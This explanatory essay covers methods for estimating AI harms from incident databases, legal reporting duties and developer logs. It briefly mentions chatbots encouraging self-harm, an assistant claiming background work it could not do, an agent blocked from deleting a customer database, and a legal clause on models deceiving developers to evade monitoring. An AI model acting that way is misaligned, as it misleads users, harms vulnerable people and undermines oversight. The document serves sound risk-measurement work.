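# Identifying the hazards, vulnerabilities and exposure factors of AI systems from data

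## What hazards, vulnerabilities and exposure factors are, and why look for them in data

Companies, hospitals, police forces and individuals use AI systems to answer questions, sort applications, drive cars and write software. Some of these uses injure people, cost them money or violate their rights. AI risk assessment means working out which harms to expect, how often, and for whom. It has relied heavily on expert judgement. But the use of AI systems also leaves records, such as news stories, complaints, court filings, conversation logs and crash reports, which investigators can search for the causes of harm. They can organise this search with three terms from the study of natural disasters: hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

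A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. A *vulnerability* is a property that makes harm more likely, or worse, once the hazard is present. *Exposure* is the amount of contact between the hazard and whatever it can harm, and an *exposure factor* is a circumstance that raises or lowers that amount. When a river floods, for example, the flood is the hazard. Exposure is the number of people and houses on the flood plain, so even a violent flood drowns nobody if the plain is empty. A council's decision to allow building there is an exposure factor. Crumbling flood walls and the lack of an early warning system are vulnerabilities.

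For example, people in distress, some of them suicidal, may turn to a general-purpose chatbot. The hazard is a reply that encourages self-harm or overlooks a crisis. One vulnerability may be in the software, if its safeguards hold for the first few messages but weaken after a hundred. Others are in the user, who may be very young, alone, or convinced that nobody else understands. A natural unit of exposure is a conversation between a person in distress and the chatbot. Free access at any hour and a long waiting list at the local clinic are both exposure factors. The harm is the injury or death that may follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between a hazard, which is the source of risk, and a harm, which is the adverse outcome that actually occurs.

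### The risk formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put the three terms into one line:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The formula describes the risk from one given hazard, and its "Hazard" term covers both how severe and how common that hazard is. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The formula is notional, and "×" merely indicates interaction, so it shouldn't be read as an instruction to measure three quantities and multiply them.

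In the chatbot example, different measures reduce the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A developer who retrains the model to encourage self-harm less often reduces the hazard. An operator who refers users who mention suicide to a human helpline reduces exposure. Safeguards that last through long conversations reduce the software's vulnerability, and a friend who checks in every evening reduces the user's. The risk can also rise without any change to the model, for example if a new free version doubles the number of distressed users. The terms overlap somewhat. Repairing the safeguards also makes dangerous replies rarer, so it could equally count as reducing the hazard.

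Multiplying average exposure, hazard and vulnerability can give the wrong number of injuries, as an invented example shows. Suppose people in distress have a million conversations with the chatbot in a year. Of these, 900,000 are short. One in a thousand contains a dangerous reply, and one such reply in a hundred leads to injury, which makes 900 dangerous replies and nine injuries. The other 100,000 conversations are long. One in a hundred contains a dangerous reply, and one such reply in five leads to injury, because the most isolated users talk the longest. That makes 1,000 dangerous replies and 200 injuries, for a total of 209. Across all million conversations, 0.19% contain a dangerous reply, and the average chance that such a reply would injure the user is 2.9%. An analyst who multiplied these averages would estimate only 55 injuries. The estimate is too low because hazard and vulnerability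 are both higher in the long conversations. Investigators therefore need records detailed enough to show which circumstances occur together.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version, which divides the product by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover after something goes wrong. For the chatbot, that would include a nearby emergency service.

### From floods to algorithms

Early assessors of disaster risk looked mostly at the hazard itself, such as a flood or an earthquake. According to *Vulnerability*, a guide from the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency (CDEMA), the idea of vulnerability came from the social sciences in the 1970s as a response to that view. In the same decade UNDRO, the United Nations' disaster relief office, developed a "vulnerability analysis" and tried it on Metro Manila. It then called an expert meeting in 1979, and the resulting report,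 UNDRO (1980), has separate headings for natural hazard, vulnerability and "elements at risk", which is roughly what assessors now call exposure.

Current UN definitions still separate hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that increase susceptibility to a hazard (*Vulnerability*, 2017). It defines exposure as the situation of people and assets in hazard-prone areas, and notes that exposure can be measured by the number of people there (*Exposure*, 2017). PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* treats disaster risk as the result of all three interacting.

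Climate scientists adopted the scheme too. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) stress that hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change over time. They tell people writing the UN climate panel's reports not to say that climate change increases "flood risk" if they have studied only how often or how badly rivers flood. Damage can fall even as floods become more frequent, if people move away or build better defences. The corresponding mistake with AI is to test how often a model gives dangerous answers and call the result its risk. Touzet and colleagues object to a similar practice among AI developers, who largely measure what their models can do. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and a proxy only for the hazard.

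Several groups have since applied the scheme to AI. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, used the three categories from an older risk management framework to compare 16 frameworks for assessing AI, most of them from governments. All 16 touched on vulnerability and 15 on hazard and exposure, but none specified which of these factors it was considering. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, adapted the climate panel's version, which has a fourth element, "response", for measures already in place against the risk. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for classing systems as high-risk by intended use. They would prefer that assessors study scenarios in which several factors interact, because the same kind of system can be more or less dangerous depending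 on where and on whom its owner uses it.

### Rival usages

These sources define vulnerability differently, so anyone who combines them has to translate between them. Xia and colleagues treat vulnerabilities as weaknesses inside the AI system and hazards as external to it. Ferrigno and colleagues locate vulnerability mainly in the people affected. In their example of a system that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, the vulnerabilities are attributes such as ethnicity, economic conditions and education, while poor training data is a hazard. Under Xia and colleagues' definition, poor training data would be a vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition doesn't specify where vulnerability lies, but they credit research on robustness (making models withstand attacks and unusual situations) with reducing it, which places at least some of it in the system.

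"Vulnerability" can refer to a weakness in the system or in people or organisations. Calling the first a *technical weakness* and the second *susceptibility* avoids confusion. Investigators also need different kinds of evidence for each. They usually probe software to find a technical weakness, but to find susceptibility they have to learn who gets hurt.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts, defines vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity combined. A group may therefore score high because its members have a great deal to do with AI, because they suffer badly when it fails, or for both reasons. The survey shows whom experts worry about, but its scores do not measure susceptibility alone.

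The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. *Hazard event* is a clearer name for this, because it separates the event from the underlying hazard. If the chatbot gives a user instructions for self-harm and the user shows them to a journalist instead of following them, that is one hazard event. The hazard is the chatbot's tendency to produce such replies, which may lead to thousands of hazard events or to none that anybody hears of.

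Computer security uses these terms differently. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, so a lonely user would not count as one. An exposure, as in the name of the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a mistake or setting that gives an attacker a foothold, rather than an amount of contact.

### Expert listing

Expert listing means identifying hazards by judgement. In the most structured form of it, assessors work through a system one aspect at a time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this kind, borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors start from a catalogue of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace paths from each aspect to harm in society, place likelihood and severity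 in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. An assessor of the chatbot might trace a path from its ability to hold long personal conversations to a user who comes to depend on it and then stops seeking human help.

Checklists are cheaper and more common than data analysis. Of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues examined, all 13 with a step-by-step procedure used some kind of questionnaire, which people involved with the system fill in. Xia and colleagues worry that the results reflect those people's biases, and recommend adding objective tools.

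Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey held in rounds so that participants can revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues write that such figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

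The largest expert list comes from a review of the literature. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gathers other people's lists. The team found 17,288 records, screened 7,945 of them with the help of software that ranks likely candidates, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It later added 31 more that experts recommended. From these 74 documents the team extracted 1,725 risks and sorted those that were clear enough into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Delphi panel later rated these existing 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories. Because the repository collects risks that people have written about, its growth does not show that harm has increased.

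Pooling lists fills gaps in individual frameworks, which on average covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just 7% of the frameworks mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. The main strength of expert lists is that they can include harms that have not yet happened. An incident archive cannot include the first weapon of mass destruction built with AI help until that weapon exists. Experts can also tell an investigator what to search the records for, which matters when a harm has no settled name.

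A list of this kind cannot show how often a harm occurs, to whom, or under what conditions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. Its statistics count mentions, so the finding that 62% of the risks arise after a system's release and 13% before shows where authors have looked. The distressed chatbot user falls under the subdomain "Overreliance and unsafe use", whose description includes inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. A hospital or a regulator can learn from that entry that the problem is conceivable, but not whether it occurs in one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million, or whether teenagers are in more danger than adults.

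Asking more experts does not settle such questions. In the Delphi study, overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity when experts in that field rated it, but eighth when the whole panel named its top three concerns. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement over vulnerability as largely empirical, because it concerns who comes into contact with which risks, and they think better evidence could narrow it.

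### The terms of counting

That evidence consists mostly of incidents. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The OECD counts harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the system led to them directly or indirectly. A *near miss* is an event that almost led to harm, for example when the chatbot urges a user towards suicide and a relative happens to walk in. Every near miss is what the OECD calls a hazard event, but hazard events also include those that make harm plausible without coming close to it.

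A *report* is one account of an event, such as a news article. A *record* is the database entry that gathers all the reports of one incident. Counting reports instead of records inflates the number of incidents, because a single death may produce fifty articles. Even careful grouping can split one incident into several records. For example, the OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later articles are likely to end up as a separate event.

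The *reporting rate* is the share of real incidents that appear in a given source. It is nearly always unknown and often low; the OECD believes its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide. If a database holds 40 records of harm from the chatbot, a reporting rate of 10% implies 400 incidents and a rate of 1% implies 4,000. The rate can also change over time, so a burst of press interest can double the number of records in a year when the amount of harm does not change.

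A count also needs a *denominator*, the amount of exposure to divide it by. Suppose chatbot A has 40 records and chatbot B has 10, but people in distress held 400 million conversations with A and only 20 million with B. A then has 0.1 records per million conversations and B has 0.5, so the product with fewer records looks five times as dangerous. Put together:

Incident rate = Records ÷ (Reporting rate × Exposure)

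The formula assumes that each record describes one real incident and that no incident has more than one record. Uneven reporting can easily change the comparison. If journalists report half of B's incidents and only a tenth of A's, both chatbots actually have one incident per million conversations, and the difference in their recorded rates comes from press coverage.

To estimate these quantities, an investigator typically decides what to count, collects public incident records, and then seeks the logs, complaints and monitoring records that developers and deployers hold. Sorting the reports gives a list of hazards. For each hazard, the investigator looks for technical weaknesses and for the people and organisations most easily harmed, measures exposure, and tests whether suspected factors raise the risk. Finally, the investigator estimates what the data miss, where expert lists are again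 useful, and checks the findings against independent evidence.

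## Choosing what to count and collecting public incident records

An investigator needs a question before a dataset, because public incident databases hold thousands of records and most are irrelevant to any one concern. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly advises organisations setting up a new collection that their goal should guide who collects what, when, where and how. The question "Are chatbots dangerous to people in distress?" is no guide to what to count, because a death, a lawsuit, a worrying survey and a screenshot of a cruel reply are all relevant to it but can't be added together.

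### Writing the question

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed form for such questions, called SORT after its four parts. The Subject is who or what is at risk. The Opportunity is what exposes the subject to the hazard. The Risk event is the harm to count, and the Timeframe is the period in which to count it. Together they form the question "Among S that O, how many R per T?" The team took the idea from PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), which doctors use to turn a worry about treatment into a question research can answer.

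Their worked example concerns chatbots and self-harm. In slightly simpler words, it asks:

> Among conversations between people in the United States and AI chatbots (S) in which the user looks for help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm (O), how many include a reply that encourages or fails to discourage the user (R) per calendar year (T)?

The subject and the opportunity define exposure, so they give the denominator of an incident rate, and the risk event gives the numerator. Writing out the parts also requires decisions that a looser question would leave implicit. The subject here is a conversation, so a user who talks to the chatbot about suicide on 40 nights counts 40 times. The risk event is a bad reply, so a reply that the user dismisses counts as much as one that precedes a death.

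An investigator who cares mainly about deaths would instead ask how many people in the United States who discuss suicide with a chatbot die by suicide each calendar year after it encouraged them. The two questions need different sources, because newspapers report deaths but seldom report bad replies. Public databases can therefore give a rough minimum for deaths, but they hold very little about replies, so an investigator studying replies needs the developer's logs.

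A question can also be too narrow for the available records. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a language model's assistance. A database search would find few *full matches*, records that fit every part of the question, but many *partial matches*, which fit only some parts. Records of adults who died don't match the subject, and records of teenagers who survived an attempt don't match the risk event. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the question is too specific, and the partial matches show which part is too narrow.

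Suppose a search finds three full matches, all teenagers who died, and 45 partial ones, of which 30 concern adults who died and 15 concern teenagers who survived. With three cases a year, a single extra death would look like a jump of a third. Dropping the age limit gives 33 full matches, which is enough for a cautious comparison between years, but the result is no longer specific to teenagers. An investigator whose job is to protect teenagers should probably keep the narrow question and admit that it can't be answered from public records. Anyone who widens the question should do so before looking at the trend, because otherwise they could easily keep changing the criteria until the numbers rise.

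### Near misses and issues

Sources disagree about whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. The OECD counts an event only if harm occurred, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is similar. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also accepts near misses, under the name "near harm".

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets two conditions for classifying an event as near harm. The AI system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have led to harm, and something independent of the system must have interrupted that chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets both conditions, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't, because the safeguard worked as designed. A voice-cloning scam counts if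 a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't count if nobody relies on it, and neither does a suicidal crisis in which the chatbot itself refers the user to a helpline.

Near misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. People rarely report near misses to newspapers, and a smaller share of near misses than of deaths is almost certainly reported. An investigator listing hazards should therefore keep every near miss, but one estimating a rate should count near misses and deaths separately.

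McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second category, the *issue*, for submissions that describe a danger but no event. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. None documented a misidentification, so the editors had no incident to record. They could have treated the system's existence alone as a violation of privacy and equal treatment, but then they would have had to ask whether the checkpoint's human staff would do the same harm without it. Filing the reports as issues let the editors keep them in the database without deciding whether the system's existence counted as an incident.

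An issue is close to what the OECD calls a hazard event, although it can also be an ongoing danger that isn't tied to a specific event. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) announced a plan to align the two categories. Until that happens, anyone who combines the databases should check which category each record came from.

### One incident or many

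A popular chatbot might give the same dangerous reply to a thousand people, which is too many cases for editors to write up in full. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the *variant*, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already in the database. For example, every misidentification by the same facial recognition system at a checkpoint would be a variant. Editors research the original case and file the others under it with an extra number, so AIID:500.12 would be the twelfth variant of incident 500.

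Whether to count variants separately depends on the purpose. The thousand replies are one entry in a list of hazards, but they are a thousand events in a rate, so counting only incidents would make the rate too low by a factor of a thousand.

Other harms are hard to divide into incidents. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the algorithm entered the process and hard to say when the harm ended. The AIID records the affair as one incident, although each family's case could reasonably count as its own. For disinformation campaigns, Atherton and McGregor let editors record both the whole campaign and its separate episodes if both are useful. That helps readers who look up cases, but anyone who simply counts records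 will count some of the harm twice. Sidhu and colleagues still list this as an open problem because there is no agreement on when an incident begins and ends, or on how to count harm that one model causes to many people.

Counting records and counting instances of harm can give very different totals. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for records that fit their self-harm question, and it found 12 full matches for 2025. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which a chatbot gave a bad reply. The other three were *composite stories*, which describe a general pattern or many cases instead of one event. The model also estimated that the 12 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in total. Nearly all of these came from two of the composite stories, one of them about OpenAI's own figures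 on users who show signs of suicidal thinking.

A practical answer is to give each record a low and high estimate of the number of events it covers, as the team did, and to report composite stories separately. Otherwise one press release can outweigh every individual case in the database.

### How the public databases get their records

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass, in order, before it appears in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, and someone has to recognise that AI played a part. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definitions. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

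Some kinds of harm are more likely to pass the filters than others. A fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media will almost certainly get through. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to bring a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem. Similarly, the databases will probably include the death of an American teenager whose parents sue a chatbot company, but will not include the death of an elderly man whose family never looks at his phone.

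Part of the AI Incident Database's initial collection came from Google searches. According to the database's account of its history, the searchers opened relevant links on the first three pages of results and left out cases that were hypothetical or academic or had caused no real harm. The database now relies on submissions. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence that most contributors read an article and send it in, although some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Human editors then check that the source describes a specific event and that the database doesn't already contain it. They also apply a "but-for" test by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

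Because there are so few regular contributors, their interests and reading habits shape the data. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) gained two records, a few days apart, of police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew, one in California and one in Kansas. The news report on the Kansas case dated from October 2022, which suggests that someone had searched for such cases, so the two records are not evidence that this kind of stalking was increasing. In the same week, editors added an October 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich, based on a news report about the indictment, which described how the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. Editors date incidents by when they happened where they can, so the totals for 2022 and 2024 both rose in 2026. Recent years in the AIID are therefore always incomplete, and an apparent fall in the latest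 year may only mean that contributors have not yet added all its incidents.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions, and its editors curate the records by hand. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The event may have caused harm or only threatened it. Under this definition, scandals are more likely to qualify than slow damage such as years of unfair credit scores. The repository also covers controversies, and automated systems that another database might not class as AI. Its dates often give only the month or year, which makes it hard to study what happened just before or after a product launch.

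The OECD monitor uses software to select and classify news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that carry an AI tag, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". A small language model discards those that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazard events and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

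This gives the monitor far more reach than volunteers have. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazard events. But it contains many more duplicates and composite stories than the AIID. Its four-day limit on adding articles means that a death, the company's apology and the lawsuit can all become separate entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for their self-harm question, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID, with roughly a tenth as many entries, had six individual cases for 2025.

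A language model writes each summary in the monitor when the event is added, using three articles from prominent outlets, so facts that emerge later in court may be missing. This procedure began in November 2024. Earlier entries came from an older method, and the OECD has been relabelling them, so a sudden change in the counts around that month could come from the change of method.

All three databases depend heavily on the press, so an incident's appearance in all of them may show only that it was widely covered. Narrower collections can do better on their own subject because their compilers can apply expertise that a general editor lacks. Paeth and colleagues mention one collection for political deepfakes and another for lawsuits over AI.

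### What companies must report by law

Companies know of incidents that no journalist hears about, and several laws now oblige them to tell the authorities.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
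| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours |

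The EU Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or later. Anyone expecting reports on a particular kind of system will need to check which date now applies.

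California's law has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list the four things that it treats as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
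- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the legislature adopted California's definition instead. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the 72-hour deadline and says the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

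These definitions leave out most of the cases that a researcher studying chatbots and self-harm would want. A user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot fits none of California's four categories. It could count as a serious incident in the EU if the chatbot runs on a model that the Act classifies as a systemic risk and the model led to the death at least indirectly.

Even then, outsiders might never learn of it, because none of the four provisions requires anyone to publish the individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them. For now, the laws mainly help regulators and the people who work with them. Researchers studying driverless cars, however, can use the crash filings that American road safety regulators require.

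### Pooling three databases

Each public database misses incidents that the others record, so an investigator may want to combine them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to compare incidents with what companies had told investors. They counted each harmful event or continuous episode, together with any lawsuits, fines and recalls that followed, as one incident. Their procedure had six steps.

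1. They joined records from different databases that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. They screened the OECD events that no AIID or AIAAIC record covered. A language model read each summary and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system was part of how it came about. Ordinary malware and computer failures didn't qualify unless the summary mentioned AI.
3. They formed clusters of records that lay within 45 days of each other and had similar titles and summaries. The measure of similarity gives extra weight to unusual words that two texts share. It runs from 0 to 1, and they set a low threshold of 0.2 so as to catch most possible matches.
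4. They had a language model split each cluster into incidents. It joined records of the same event, the same continuous episode or a response to either. It kept apart similar events, the same harm by different companies, and articles about trends. When unsure, it kept records apart.
5. They protected the decisions of human editors. The splitting step could never merge two AIID or AIAAIC records. For these, the model compared likely pairs one at a time, and it did the same for groups that an earlier split might have cut in two. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, two further runs checked the pair without seeing that verdict, and the majority decided.
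6. They gave each incident the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record or, if it had none, of its earliest record.

The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the two curated databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The monitor had held more than twice that many entries a few months earlier, so screening and grouping removed over half of them or merged them into other incidents.

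The instruction is to keep records apart when unsure because losing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. Suppose two teenagers die in the same month after talking to the same chatbot. One had talked to it every night for a year, and the other had received a dangerous reply within minutes. If the software merges their records, one death drops out of the count. The remaining record may also describe only the long conversations, so the investigator never learns that the safeguards can fail within minutes. If the software had instead left three records for the two deaths, a careful reader could still have spotted the duplicate.

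Duplicates do distort rates, however. An incident that stays in the news for a year produces more duplicates than one covered in a single local article, so famous companies will tend to look worse than they are. Some duplicates probably remain among the 6,129 incidents, because an article on a lawsuit a year after a death falls outside the 45-day window. Articles about trends can also be counted as separate incidents if they report real harm and so pass the screen. An investigator who needs a rate could check a random sample by hand. If 12 of 100 sampled incidents repeated others, the true total would be about 12% lower.

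The pool may still include near misses that AIID or AIAAIC editors had accepted, because the test for actual harm applied only to the OECD's events. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where they had both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after in a quarter of cases. A chart by database date can therefore place harm in the wrong year, or make it appear to follow a safety measure that was actually introduced after the harm began.

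A smaller team can use software to find candidate matches and leave the decision to an editor. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained a model to compare the text of a new AIID report with all existing incidents and rank them by similarity. Given the title and description, it placed the right incident among its top three 98% of the time. With the title alone, its success rate was 77%, and a traditional keyword method's was 58%. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the experiment does not show whether the model can recognise a new incident, which a mistaken match would leave uncounted.

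### Grading the evidence that AI was involved

Each record in the pool is still based on someone's claim. Atherton and McGregor state that the AIID collects public allegations without determining whether every factual claim in them is true. An investigator should therefore note how good the evidence for each record is before counting anything.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, has a usable three-grade scale for the evidence that AI was used. A case is *confirmed* if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as the provider's logs or recovered prompts. It is *strong* if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code comments that look machine-written. It is *suspected* if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand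 or only the attacker's boast. The site classes a deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong as confirmed, and an attempt to clone the voice of Ferrari's chief executive as suspected.

By 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023, of which 146 were graded confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. The evidence for about half of them is therefore inference or something weaker. The compilers also record how many independent publishers reported each attack, and only 57 attacks had two or more. This count is a separate measure from the grade, since a provider's own logs can confirm an attack that nobody else reports.

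With chatbots, the doubt is usually about what caused the harm. A transcript in a court file may prove that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, but it is much harder to establish whether the user would have died anyway. Paeth and colleagues accept that such but-for questions sometimes can't be answered. It makes sense to give each record two grades, one for whether the AI system did what the report describes and one for whether that contributed to the harm. A death could then be graded "confirmed" on the first and "suspected" on the second.

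Coders should also save the passage that supports each grade. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the technical causes of AIID incidents in which coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the relevant text with their reasons. If a trial or investigation later reveals new facts, another coder can change the grade without starting again.

The investigator can then run every count twice, once with all the records and once with only the confirmed ones. If a rise in incidents among teenagers appears in the full set but not among confirmed cases, it may come from doubtful reports. But the confirmed set is also biased, because confirmation often depends on a company examining its logs and publishing what it finds. A developer that never examines its logs could easily appear to be the safest if only confirmed cases are counted.

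## Using logs, complaints and monitoring records held by developers and deployers

A company that runs a chatbot usually has records of the chatbot's dangerous replies, including those the press never reports, and of the millions of harmless conversations needed for the denominator of an incident rate. For example, OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking only because it could search its own logs.

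Company files also contain near misses, and harms too small or too private to report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes several from ChatGPT. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data and received one that removed entire rows, which wiped out everything the user had. Another waited hours for work that the chatbot said it would do in the background, although it had no way to do so. A third got step-by-step help with making a girl cry. A mistake like the faulty macro belongs on a list of hazards if it happens ten thousand times a year, even though no journalist would write about a single lost spreadsheet.

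### Conversation logs and agent logs

A conversation log preserves the exact words in order, so it can show that a chatbot's safeguards held for thirty messages and failed at the hundredth. It usually doesn't show what happened afterwards. If a user stops writing after a dangerous reply, the log looks the same whether that person went to sleep, switched to another chatbot or died. It also shows a user's age, illness or loneliness only if the user mentions them.

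An *agent* is an AI system that acts, for example by running commands or editing files, and its log covers actions as well as words. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents. The monitoring software reads every message, the model's written reasoning, and each tool call (a request to another program) with its output. Logs like these are a particularly good source of near misses. If a permission setting blocked an agent from deleting a customer database, nobody outside the company would hear of it, but the log would contain the command, the refusal and whatever the agent tried next. But the log may not show damage to other people's systems.

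Logs alone may not explain why something went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping records of changes to an agent's task and permissions, and organisational records such as which safeguards were in force and who approved a change. The evidence may also be split between companies. A developer may hold the model's replies, while the deployer, such as a clinic that built an app on the model, knows who its users are. An investigator may need both sets of records to connect a dangerous reply with an injury.

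### Sorting a million conversations

Nobody can read a million conversations, and a keyword search finds only what the investigator already suspects. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, built to find patterns in conversations without fixing the categories beforehand.

1. **Extract attributes.** For each conversation, the software notes attributes such as length, language and topic. It counts the turns directly and has a language model write the topic, for example "coping with a break-up".
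2. **Embed and cluster.** Another model turns each topic description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into groups. It places a number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
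3. **Describe the clusters.** A language model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. **Build a hierarchy.** The software arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
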